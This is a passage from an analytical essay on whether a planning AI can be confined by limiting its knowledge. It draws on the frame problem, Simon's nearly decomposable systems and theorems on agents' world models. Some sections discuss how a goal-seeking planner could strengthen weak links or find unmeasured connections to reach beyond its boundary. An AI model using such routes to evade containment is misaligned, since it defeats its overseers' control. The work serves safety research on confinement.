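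It would be better to have a single default rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If you later learn that someone moved the box into a pot of red paint, you have to be able to withdraw the conclusion that it is still blue. Researchers developed logics that allow this, but these sometimes gave unexpected results. In the *Yale shooting problem*, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A careless version of the default rule permits a sequence of events in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives, because that sequence contains no more changes than the expected one.

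Raymond Reiter published a tidier method in 1991, under a title that included the words "a simple solution (sometimes)". Instead of going through the actions and asking what each leaves alone, Reiter went through the facts and asked what could change each of them. The result is one *successor-state axiom* per fact:

F holds after action a ⟺ a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

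For the box, this becomes

A is blue after a ⟺ a paints A blue, or A was blue before and a does not paint A another colour.

Moving doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it cannot affect the colour, and no separate axiom is needed to state this. Twenty of these axioms, one for each fact, replace both the 20 effects and the 180 non-effects. Ten further statements give the conditions under which each action is possible, and others establish that different names stand for different actions.

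The double arrow means that box A is blue *only* if one of the listed things happened, and the saving comes from that "only". Whoever writes the axiom therefore has to be sure that the list is complete. The axiom would be false if, for example, a neighbour painted the box or five summers of sunshine changed its colour, and the list left those events out. In their lectures, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list what the basic version of this logic leaves out, including hidden events from outside, unnamed events and two actions at once. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* suggests that the need for a complete list may be an ultimate limit, because there is no uniform strategy for deciding which agents in a domain can affect which facts.

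Later versions handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". For confinement, though, the solution only gives people a compact way to write down a domain's boundary after they have decided where it is.

### Everything that could stop a boat

Even a complete list of an action's effects would not be enough, because the action can fail. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two. The puzzle's wording leaves out how boats work, so a program needs a general rule, such as "if people get into a boat at one bank and row to the other, they will be at the other bank". That rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. You can add exceptions for these cases,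 but a critic can always think of another, and one of McCarthy's examples is a hawk that drops a cow turd into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. No finite list covers everything that could prevent an action from working, which is known as the *qualification problem*.

McCarthy proposed *circumscription* as a possible solution, which means assuming that the obstacles you can derive from what you know are the only ones. If nothing you know implies a leak, you assume there is none, and you withdraw that assumption if water comes in. McCarthy acknowledged that this yields conjectures rather than proofs, and thought it accounted for some of the successes and errors of human reasoning.

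In most planning programs, people work out beforehand what each action will change. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, describes how this works in STRIPS, a format from 1971 that most later planners adopted in some form. For each action, a person lists its conditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The program only searches for a sequence of actions whose lists fit together.

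Pollock's example is feeding a cat. You open a tin, put the food in a bowl and put the bowl in front of the cat. This fails if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or afraid of the dishwasher. Feeding also makes the cat slightly heavier. Hardly anybody would list that effect, but it is the most important one if the cat is balancing on a board that is about to give way. So the right list of effects depends on the problem, and Pollock concludes that the person who writes it generally has to solve the problem first, which makes the planner superfluous.

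This conclusion is a bit too strong, since the person who writes the lists for a warehouse robot can reuse them for thousands of deliveries. But the difficulty is real for a confined AI whose job is to find new cures, because the people who decide what it needs to know about the world outside medicine would have to guess which facts will matter to treatments nobody has thought of yet.

McCarthy's view of plans that involve other people is more encouraging. If a plan needs people's cooperation, or has to overcome their opposition, the planner may have to work out what they want. Often, however, it can treat them as machines with known inputs and outputs. A shop assistant will hand over the goods in exchange for the price, and a customer who tried to exploit the assistant's private hopes would be invading their privacy. The customer's plan depends on a person, as the dependence claim says,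 but it requires only a very simple model of that person.

### Three robots and a bomb

Philosophers took the frame problem to be the larger problem of how a planner with a great many beliefs can find the few that bear on what it is doing before it is too late. Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), illustrates this *relevance problem* with a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to get the battery, but the bomb is also on the wagon and comes out with it.

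The designers then build R1D1, which works out the implications of its actions before acting. It has so many implications to work through that it is still deducing when the bomb goes off. Their last robot, R2D1, can tell which implications are irrelevant and is supposed to ignore them. According to Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), it is busy identifying all the things it should ignore when its bomb explodes.

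Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, thought the difficulty was more fundamental than speed. He thought any belief may bear on any other, just as a fact from one scientific field can unexpectedly settle a question in another. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but it is a mystery how anyone would know to look up that pair. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

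Restricting a planner to what is relevant in its context doesn't help much, because the planner then has to recognise the context. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, which effects are relevant depends on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus argued that a program which identifies its context by relevant features needs a wider context to pick out those features, and so on without end.

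Fodor also questioned the assumption that most actions leave most things alone. He defined a particle as a *fridgeon* whenever his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. The example is silly, but it shows that the count of "20 facts" above depended on someone first choosing a vocabulary in which most things stay the same. The people who mark out a domain make the same kind of choice when they decide, for example, that a drug's price is not one of its properties.

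Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophers' versions of the problem as only superficially related to the original technical one about axioms. They are also better kept apart when discussing confinement, because the technical problem has good solutions and arises inside a boundary that someone has drawn, whereas the relevance problem is whether anyone can draw that boundary safely.

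### How people get away with it

One reply to Fodor is that a planner doesn't always have to be right. A program can use what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts that an action obviously concerns and assuming the rest haven't changed. A robot that takes a cup from the cupboard records the cup's new position without checking whether there is a spoon in it. Sometimes there is, and the robot's record of the spoon's position is then wrong. But people forget spoons too, and beginners at chess overlook consequences that are visible on the board. If bounded reasoning is good enough for people, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

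Fodor answered that rules of thumb only move the difficulty. A rule such as "ignore spoons" saves time, but something has to determine which things the rule covers, and that was the original question. He is right that appealing to such rules doesn't explain how people judge relevance, but it does show that they manage without a guarantee of being right. That is enough to refute the claim that a successful planner must model the whole world.

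Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggest that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, with no central judge sorting through all its beliefs. Each process responds to a particular kind of information, and the winners of a competition among them put their contribution into a shared "global workspace", where all the others can use it. In Dennett's room, a process that deals with bombs would already be active, without having to be consulted. This removes the need to examine irrelevant beliefs one by one, although each process must still have some way to recognise when it is relevant.

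Another explanation locates much of the intelligence in people's surroundings. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, argues that everyday life is "almost wholly routine" and takes place in a "fundamentally benign world" that people continually shape. They don't need a complete plan, because they can decide again at every moment what to do next. McCarthy had similarly noticed that experienced air travellers rarely wonder in advance how they will get from one gate to another, because they trust that there will be signs.

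The traveller's ignorance is safe because other people have put up signs and the traveller can read them. A confined planner may well benefit from other people's work too, since laboratories and hospitals are full of arrangements that make things go as expected, but a knowledge boundary takes away its ability to read the signs. Pollock also ignores the board under the cat on most days, but he can notice that it is creaking. A planner can safely leave something out of its plan if it can still think about it when it becomes important. Otherwise, a person has to do that instead.

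This arrangement is tolerable as long as surprises are rare and plans are short. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of failing because of something outside the domain, and failures are independent. A 10-step plan then has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of avoiding such failures, and a 100-step plan has about a 37% chance. Pollock's point that people look for plans that will probably work, rather than certainly work, is a good defence of the 10-step plan. Someone has to monitor a 100-step plan and repair it along the way.

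### One planning domain

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that for agents of unlimited scope, such as a rover exploring an unknown planet, "there is just one planning domain — the world". One reason is that plans with different purposes interfere with each other. A delivery vehicle with a low battery might do best to recharge before it drops off a parcel, but if it decides to use a cheaper charging station across town, it may do better to deliver the parcel first. The two plans interact because the same vehicle has to carry out both.

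Another reason is that a small plan can always be beaten by a larger one. Suppose an office robot has to take a document to one of two offices, and going to office 1 is worth a net 8 points while going to office 2 is worth 7. If recharging is worth 4 points, "go to office 2 and then recharge" outscores "go to office 1" by 11 to 8. "Go to office 1 and then recharge" is worth 12, but adding yet another errand to the trip to office 2 can beat that. The only plan that cannot be beaten in this way is a plan for everything, which no real agent could find. Pollock concludes that an agent in the real world should make many small plans and judge them by what they add to its plans as a whole, rather than look for the best plan.

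Pollock's claim depends on the words "of unlimited scope", so it does not prove that confinement is hopeless. People who propose a confined AI want to limit its scope, and Pollock grants that a mail-delivery robot might do well in a "carefully crafted planning domain". Pollock also thinks the rover can act on small plans without modeling everything, though an unlimited range of things might one day force it to revise those plans.

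Another risk of crafting a limited domain is that the simplified description may misrepresent the problem. Srivastava and colleagues show in *Metaphysics of planning domain descriptions* (2015) that even when a real problem and a simple abstraction of it both have solutions, the abstraction's solution may not work in reality. They see evidence of this in robotics, where one program typically chooses the tasks and another works out the movements.

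A robot arm is moving two mugs on a crowded shelf. The task planner represents only that both mugs are on the shelf, so it plans to put down the red mug and then pick up the blue one. Whether the arm can reach the blue mug depends on exactly where it put the red one, which the planner can't represent. McCarthy had complained of the same gap in 1977, noting that programs could represent that block A was on block B, but not where on block B, or how much room was left. If the blocks are real, even a blocks world is affected by facts outside its boundary.

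Srivastava and colleagues also offer remedies. One is to let the description say that the mug will end up at *some* suitable spot, and choose the spot later. Another is to use algorithms that start with an incorrect description and still arrive at a correct plan. So a simplified domain can still work, provided that something checks the plan against the fuller world and returns the results to the planner. In robotics, that can be a geometry program that contains no information about people. It is less obvious what would check a plan to change how hospitals treat cancer.

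Because of the relevance problem, nobody can guarantee in advance that outside factors will never matter inside a real field. Herbert Simon expected outside influences to be usually weak enough to neglect. Whether he was right depends on how the world is structured, which arguments about logic cannot settle.

### Language models and relevance

Language models have changed this debate because they handle relevance fairly well without hand-written rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave 13 model set-ups ten facts about a city and asked which mattered for a walk to the library. The facts included children playing in a square, mimosa in bloom, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment and delays at the station. Oka then told the models that the path near the café was closed and that the visitor also wanted to take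 a train to a museum, so the delays, previously irrelevant, now mattered. Several commercial models, including ChatGPT o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored consistently high over five attempts, while the results of the small open models varied.

This is better than R2D1 managed, but the test is easier than Dennett's room because every fact that could matter was on a list of ten. That makes the city a microworld described in prose. The test doesn't address Fodor's question of how anyone finds the right ten facts in the first place.

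Language models have had more trouble with longer chains of actions. *ProRAC* (2025) presents a method for having a language model work through a series of actions while tracking the changing situation. With both this method and ordinary prompting, the remaining errors were familiar ones. Models lost track of what an action leaves unchanged, missed its indirect effects, or overlooked a condition it required. Problems with many interacting objects were especially hard. The best model tested was DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have long overtaken, so such mistakes are probably rarer now.

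In one respect this history supports the Dreyfus brothers. They thought common sense might be a skill people learn from a vast number of cases, rather than a theory someone could write down. In the 1980s they considered neural networks a plausible alternative to programs like SHRDLU. Language models are neural networks, and they learned to pick out what matters by training on an enormous range of human writing.

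The only machines that have made much progress on the relevance problem learned about nearly everything, and that breadth may be why they can tell a collapsing building from a flowering tree. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to confine an AI by keeping it ignorant. An AI that had read only medicine might judge relevance very well among enzymes and tumours, where it had seen many cases, but it would have no such experience with a supplier's late delivery. Limits on what an AI may do, or on which results count towards its score, don't have this drawback because they don't restrict what it knows.

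## Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon gave the best general reason to expect causal boundaries in the world. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that most complex systems consist of parts made of smaller parts, as a body consists of organs and organs consist of cells. He called this structure a hierarchy, even where nobody is in charge. The small parts inside one large part affect each other strongly, while the large parts affect each other only weakly. If the fields people work in are also like this, a planner could ignore most of the world and lose very little.

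### The two watchmakers

Simon uses a parable to explain why such systems should be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

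Say there is a 1% chance of a call while either of them is adding a part. Tempus needs to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the probability of that is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043,

or about one in 23,000. Hora needs only ten in a row, which has a probability of about 90%, but has to manage it 111 times per watch: for 100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch.

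The exact figure is about half that. If each part goes on safely with probability q, completing n parts in a row takes an average of

(q⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − q)

attempts to add a part, counting the wasted ones. That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon's shortcut undercounts the work that Hora finishes without interruption. Either way, Tempus goes out of business.

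Simon thinks the arithmetic of his watchmaker parable also applies to evolution, although no one does the assembling. Parts combine at random, and the combinations that happen to be stable last long enough to become parts of something bigger. Among possible complex systems, hierarchies are therefore the ones that have had time to appear.

Simon extends the argument to problem-solving. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough, because the burglar can solve each dial separately. A field that gave this kind of feedback on each part of a problem would suit a confined planner very well, since the planner could work on one part without knowing anything about the others. A chemist gets somewhat similar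 feedback when a molecule binds to its target, but binding doesn't show whether patients will keep taking the drug.

The parable explains how complicated things get built, but it doesn't show that their parts stay independent afterwards. A finished watch is a poor example of weak connections, since one broken gear can stop all the others. Living things can also lose their independence. Biologists think that mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. We and our mitochondria now need each other to survive.

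### Heat in a building

Simon's case for weak connections rests on a different example, a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies a lot from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

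Simon states two propositions about such nearly decomposable systems. In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the other rooms affect it, but only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already proved a theorem of this kind. Suppose a table shows how strongly each cubicle affects every other, with the cubicles listed room by room. The large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are small. For any chosen limit on error, if the numbers outside the blocks are small enough, there is a time T such that you can treat the rooms as completely separate until T, and each room as a single quantity after T, while staying within that limit. The theorem covers linear systems, in which doubling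 every starting value doubles every later one. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later worked out how the accuracy depends on the strength of the links between blocks.

### Four cubicles in two rooms

A small case shows where the two time scales come from. Room A has two cubicles with temperatures a₁ and a₂, and room B has two with temperatures b₁ and b₂. Heat flows between two cubicles in proportion to the difference in their temperatures. The coupling, which is the rate of flow per degree, is 1 inside a room and 0.01 between any two cubicles in different rooms. Then

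da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁) + 0.01(b₂ − a₁)

da₂/dt = (a₁ − a₂) + 0.01(b₁ − a₂) + 0.01(b₂ − a₂).

To see how fast the two cubicles in room A even out, subtract the second equation from the first. Everything to do with room B cancels except for a small contribution of 0.02, which leaves

d(a₁ − a₂)/dt = −2.02(a₁ − a₂).

The difference shrinks at a rate of 2.02, so it falls to about 37% of its starting value in 1/2.02, or about 0.5, time units. This time is its *time constant*.

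For the difference between the rooms, add the equations instead and divide by two. The flow inside the room now cancels, because whatever one cubicle loses to its neighbour the neighbour gains. If A and B are the average temperatures of the two rooms,

dA/dt = 0.02(B − A)

dB/dt = 0.02(A − B),

and therefore

d(A − B)/dt = −0.04(A − B).

The time constant is 1/0.04, or 25 time units, about 50 times as long as for the difference inside a room.

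Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 40 and 20 degrees and both cubicles in room B start at 10. Someone in the first cubicle forecasts its temperature assuming that room A is sealed.

| Time | First cubicle in A | Second cubicle in A | Room B | Forecast for the first cubicle | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 30.2 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 16.3 | 30.0 | 6.3 |
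| 100 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 30.0 | 9.8 |

At time 2 the forecast is off by less than a degree, although the first cubicle has cooled by more than ten. At time 100 the forecast is off by nearly ten degrees. A planner can therefore ignore room B when planning for the next two time units, but not for the next hundred.

The dependence claim holds for the planner with the long horizon, but that planner needs only one number about room B, the sum b₁ + b₂. Only the sum appears in the equations for room A, so it makes no difference whether the cubicles in room B are both at 10 degrees or one is at 0 and the other at 20. This is exact here because all the links between the rooms are equally strong. In less symmetrical buildings, it is approximately true once the temperatures within each room have settled.

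### How the footprint grows

The same equations show how a goal's causal footprint grows with its horizon. Of any extra heat that someone puts into room A, the share that has crossed into room B after a time h is

(1 − e^(−0.04h)) / 2.

That is 3.8% after 2 time units and 49% after 100. It can never exceed 50%, because at that point the rooms are equally warm. The building is symmetrical, so the formula also applies to heat moving from B to A. It therefore covers both halves of the footprint, which are what affects the goal and what pursuing the goal affects.

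A planner that can tolerate 5% of the heat crossing can ignore the other room for about 2.6 time units. If the links between the rooms were ten times weaker, it could ignore it for about 26. So the strength of these links determines how soon the outside world begins to matter, and better knowledge of room A doesn't postpone that moment.

If an identical building stands next door, with a coupling of 0.0001 between any two cubicles in different buildings, the temperature difference between the buildings has a time constant of 1,250. The footprint is roughly one room for a horizon of two units, one building for a horizon of a hundred, and both buildings for a horizon of several thousand. As the horizon lengthens, the footprint grows in jumps, with long stretches between them in which it barely changes.

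Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, found similar jumps in a network of 256 points, in which groups of 16 sit inside groups of 64. They imagined a walker who moves from point to point at random, and scored any set of points C over a time t by

σ(C, t) = (ρ + μ) / 2,

where ρ is the probability that the walker has not left the set by time t, and μ measures how thoroughly the walker has mixed within it, so that the starting point no longer matters. A set scores well if it is hard to leave but easy to get around in. As t increased, the best-scoring set grew from a single point to 16 points, then 64, and finally the whole network.

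This favors confinement, since it suggests that people could give a planner a somewhat longer horizon without bringing the rest of the world into its planning. But they would need to know at what horizon the next jump comes. The theorem doesn't specify this for medicine or software, so people would have to measure the strength of the links.

They would also have to count the links. Suppose the building has 100 rooms like A and B, with the same coupling of 0.01 between any two cubicles in different rooms. Each link is as weak as before, but room A now exchanges heat with 99 other rooms. The difference between a room and the rest of the building decays at a rate of 2, while differences inside a room decay at 3.98. Because the second rate is only about twice the first, there is no longer a period in which anyone could safely ignore the other rooms. Simon's building avoids this because most of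 its rooms share no wall, and cubicles without a common wall have no coupling. Simon's "empty world hypothesis" is that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", but confinement also requires the combined effect of those weak connections to be weak.

### Where the walls are thin

Simon thought economies and organisations were nearly decomposable too. The price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others, and on overall figures such as the general price level. In an office, people talk mostly to colleagues in their own department, so departmental boundaries work much like the walls between rooms.

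But Simon made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. This exception matters here because the success of most outcome-specified tasks ultimately depends on consumers. A drug company needs patients to take its drug, and the bus company needs passengers. Proposals to keep a planner ignorant of people would therefore cut it off from the one part of the economy that Simon thought had such strong and widespread links.

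Simon's reason for expecting weak links between people is also less reassuring than it was in 1962. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds, after which only weak forces remain to connect one molecule with another. Simon thought people were similar because they can hold only one conversation at a time and cannot be friends with large numbers of others. But an AI agent can run in many copies, each writing to a different person, so a company that uses one could have strong links to far more outsiders than its staff could maintain. Simon also noted that telephone wires allow strong interactions at great distances, which makes geography a poor guide to who affects whom.

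Other critics doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a system into parts. William Wimsatt's *Complexity and Organization* contrasts a piece of granite with a fruit fly. Dividing the granite by chemical composition, density or heat conductivity gives much the same pieces. Dividing the fly by organ, cell type and stage of development gives pieces that cut across one another. Medicine is surely more like the fly. A hospital's billing department belongs to medicine, finance or law depending on whether you track patients, money or complaints.

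Yu and colleagues raise a related objection to Simon and Ando's theorem, which requires every element to belong to exactly one block and every block to settle internally before much passes from any block to another. They see little reason for such uniformity to arise by itself in large, varied networks. Their own method drops the requirement. Applied to word-association data, it placed "nature" in five groups at once and left some words out of every group.

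Their version can do this because it concerns one group at a time and needs no knowledge of the rest of the network. If a group scores close to 1 at some time T, its effect on its surroundings is negligible before T, and a single number describes it well from then on. They tested this on a standard model of an electricity grid, made of three copies of a smaller grid with a few lines between them. When they replaced one of the copies with a single point, the rest of the grid behaved almost as before. When they did the same to an arbitrary but comparable piece of the diagram, the predictions were badly wrong. So Simon's defenders can give up the claim that the whole world divides neatly, and look for particular fields that have good boundaries.

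Some fields clearly don't have such boundaries. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in tightly coupled systems such as nuclear power stations, one failure leads to another faster than operators can work out what is happening. These systems have no spare time, no spare parts and few other ways to do the job. In such a plant, T may be a few seconds. However, Perrow regarded universities as loosely coupled, and a chemistry department can be badly run for years without much effect on the history department. Perrow's argument is therefore compatible with Simon's claim, provided that Simon's claim is about many systems rather than all of them.

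The theorem's restriction to linear systems is less serious than it looks, because similar results hold for some nonlinear systems. Real markets and hospitals certainly aren't linear, and *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's view of social systems significantly incomplete in the light of later complexity theory. But *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) extends the results to one kind of nonlinear economic model, and *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (Bousquet and Slotine, 2015) proves a more general version. If the effect of each part's starting condition tends to fade, and the links between parts are weaker than a critical value, the whole system behaves approximately as the sum of its parts, with a calculable error.

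Simon also considered the possibility that the world looks nearly decomposable because people fail to notice or understand any systems in which everything affects everything else. He didn't try to settle this, though the watchmakers gave him some reason to think that the hierarchies are real. A planner much more capable than people might see connections that we have missed, and those would be the hardest to guard.

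### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has more recently proposed an idea similar to Simon's view that distant things matter only in aggregate. He compares the world to the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each player repeats it correctly 95% of the time. After 50 players, the message is correct 50.3% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

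A real supply chain can work in much the same way. A strike at a chemical plant has a history, with grievances and personalities on both sides, but it reaches a hospital three companies away as a late delivery and a higher price. If a planner at the hospital knows the delivery date and the price, it has nearly all the information it can use. The loss of detail along the chain also makes it hard for the planner to influence the strikers.

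But Wentworth's *Telephone Theorem* is weaker than this example. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* restates it for a chain in which each message depends only on the one before. Infinitely far down the chain, passing the message on once more loses no further information about the original. The theorem doesn't limit how much information is left by then, and it holds even if every message is a perfect copy, as when an email is forwarded through a thousand people. According to the *Overview*, the theorem doesn't prove that distant things interact only through small summaries, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It also describes only what happens infinitely far down the chain, and a hospital may be only two phone calls from the chemical plant.

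*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for conditions that guarantee two agents can translate each other's concepts if they make the same predictions. This matters for confinement because a planner told to stay within medicine might divide up the world differently from the people who instructed it. If medicine met these conditions, the planner and its owners could at least mean the same thing by "medicine", but the paper doesn't show that medicine meets them.

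### A planner that can open doors

In Simon's building example, the theorem describes heat spreading passively through walls of fixed thickness. A planner, however, may look for whichever weak connection between subsystems best serves its goals.

A planner can push harder than ordinary disturbances do. Suppose it heats room A to 40 degrees and keeps it there. Room B, which starts at 10 degrees, reaches only 11.2 after two time units, compared with 10.8 in the undisturbed building. But after a hundred time units it reaches 35.9 instead of 19.8. In the version by Yu and colleagues, the error bound is also proportional to the largest outside input, so a guarantee that is adequate for ordinary disturbances may be useless for much larger ones.

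If opening the door between the rooms raised the coupling between their cubicles from 0.01 to 1, the difference between the rooms would shrink by 98% in a single time unit, and the short horizon would no longer protect room B from the heater. People and institutions often strengthen connections in a similar way, by signing a contract or hiring somebody's former colleague.

The planner may also find links that nobody has measured. Simon proposed to identify social groups by observing who interacts with whom, which shows people's habits but not what would happen if those habits changed. A cancer institute and the local newspaper may not interact in a normal year, yet a front-page story could double the institute's donations. Suppose a planner could contact 1,000 outsiders, of whom 999 would each raise its score by 0.01 and one would raise it by 50. Contacting one at random raises the score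 by 0.06 on average, so someone who surveyed random contacts would probably conclude that outsiders hardly matter. A planner that searches for the best contact gains 50. Strictly speaking, a field with such a link was never nearly decomposable, but its owners had no way to tell.

Evolution shows that whether a system is nearly decomposable can depend on the moves available. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues asked when a population settles around one successful set of genes long before it reaches others. They found that a wide range of cases met Simon and Ando's conditions if genes changed only by occasional mutations, but that the conditions were difficult to meet when parents' genes could recombine. A mutation changes one thing at a time, while recombination can produce offspring that differ from each parent in many ways at once. A planner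 that can devise entirely new strategies is more like recombination, so how slowly influence has spread beyond a field in the past may be a poor guide to how fast the planner could spread it.

An active element can cause trouble without being clever. Bousquet and Slotine add an air conditioner to a building much like Simon's, meant to bring two rooms on different floors to the same temperature, and suppose that somebody has mixed up the thermostats, so that it makes the warm room warmer and the cold room colder. When the coupling between the floors is half the critical value, the building still settles down as it should. At two and a half times the critical value it can come to rest in several different states, and at five times it is often unstable. How much harm the faulty machine does therefore depends on how well the floors are insulated from each other.

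The best reply on Simon's behalf is that weak links limit the damage a planner does while people find out what is wrong, and make the other boundaries easier to impose, even though they don't make the planner safe by themselves. If a field has only a few important links to the outside, people can block or monitor each one. An action boundary is realistic around a remote laboratory with one supplier and one telephone, but not around a hospital where everybody emails everybody else.

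Organisation theorists distinguish a modular system, whose parts hardly depend on each other, from a nearly decomposable one, in which some dependence remains however hard the designers try to remove it. According to *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence*, this remaining dependence creates a need for coordination. In an ordinary company, managers coordinate by talking to other departments. If a confined planner may not do that, its owners have to do it instead, and more often the longer the planner's horizon is.

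## What theorems say a competent agent must model

Where the boundaries Simon described exist, a planner doesn't need to know much about what lies beyond them. Other researchers ask what any agent must know to perform well. The most quoted answer is the *good regulator theorem*, which the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were literally true, a planner that kept a hospital running would have to be a model of the hospital, including the people in it.

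Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only some good regulators, the ones that aren't "unnecessarily complex", according to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025). Even those can be trivial. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem technically establishes only that there is an optimal regulator that responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and the response can be the same for every state. A freezer that runs at full power all year keeps peas frozen in any weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching the freezer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

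### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, proved a more precise result about an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision, and gets a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Somebody then intervenes in the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value, or by tossing a coin to decide whether to fix it. The agent is told what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Its *regret* is the expected score it loses compared with the best possible decision.

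If the agent's regret is small after every such intervention, on any variable and including random mixtures of them, then in almost all cases its decisions reveal an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The model is exact for a perfect agent, and for small regret, its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

To see how decisions can reveal a model, take a kiosk owner who stocks either ice cream or soup for the next day and scores 1 if the choice suits the weather. The day will be hot with an unknown probability p. Suppose a magician makes it hot with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of a hot day is then

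q + (1 − q)p,

and a perfect kiosk owner switches from soup to ice cream when this passes one half. If the switch comes at q = 2/7, then p must be 0.3. The orders alone have revealed how often it is hot. The proof uses many such switching points to work out which variables affect which, and how strongly.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on them, so the doctor needs a good causal model of the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms to make good decisions. Richens and Everitt conclude that a medical AI with the same ability would need a similarly accurate model.

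This result is the best support so far for the dependence claim. The model covers only what lies upstream of the score, which is half of the goal's causal footprint, so the result doesn't support the whole-world claim. It also assumes an agent that can cope with a wide range of changes. A hospital planner that never has to cope with a change of government could do excellent work for years without modelling elections. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that can cope with fewer changes would reveal less complete models. Even an agent that copes with all of them may miss weak causal links if it has some regret.

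Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as the kiosk owner's decision doesn't affect the weather. This assumption excludes most outcome-steering. It mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the result to hold without it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

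### Achieving long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to achieve many different goals in its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates P̂ of all the probabilities P.

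A goal is an ordered list of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several lists. Its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. The agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest achievable probability.

With δ = 0.2, for example, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a task where the best possible agent succeeds half the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine a world model whose errors satisfy

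|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the true probability of some result is 0.2. If an agent fails 10% of the time at depth 101, the error is at most 0.06. The limit is roughly the same for an agent that fails 90% of the time at depth 1,001. So an agent that usually fails must still contain an accurate model if it achieves very long goals often enough.

Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the limit on the error for the agent with the 10% failure rate is almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the agent has no idea the event can happen. It may still be possible to keep a planner ignorant of particular events, as long as they are rare.

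### How to extract the model

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watching what it does first. Suppose a planner sends a bus to the hospital by the ring road, and somebody wants to find out how often it would arrive on time. The planner gets this goal:

*Either press the red button and then arrive on time on at most k of the next 20 trips, or press the green button and then arrive on time on more than k of them.*

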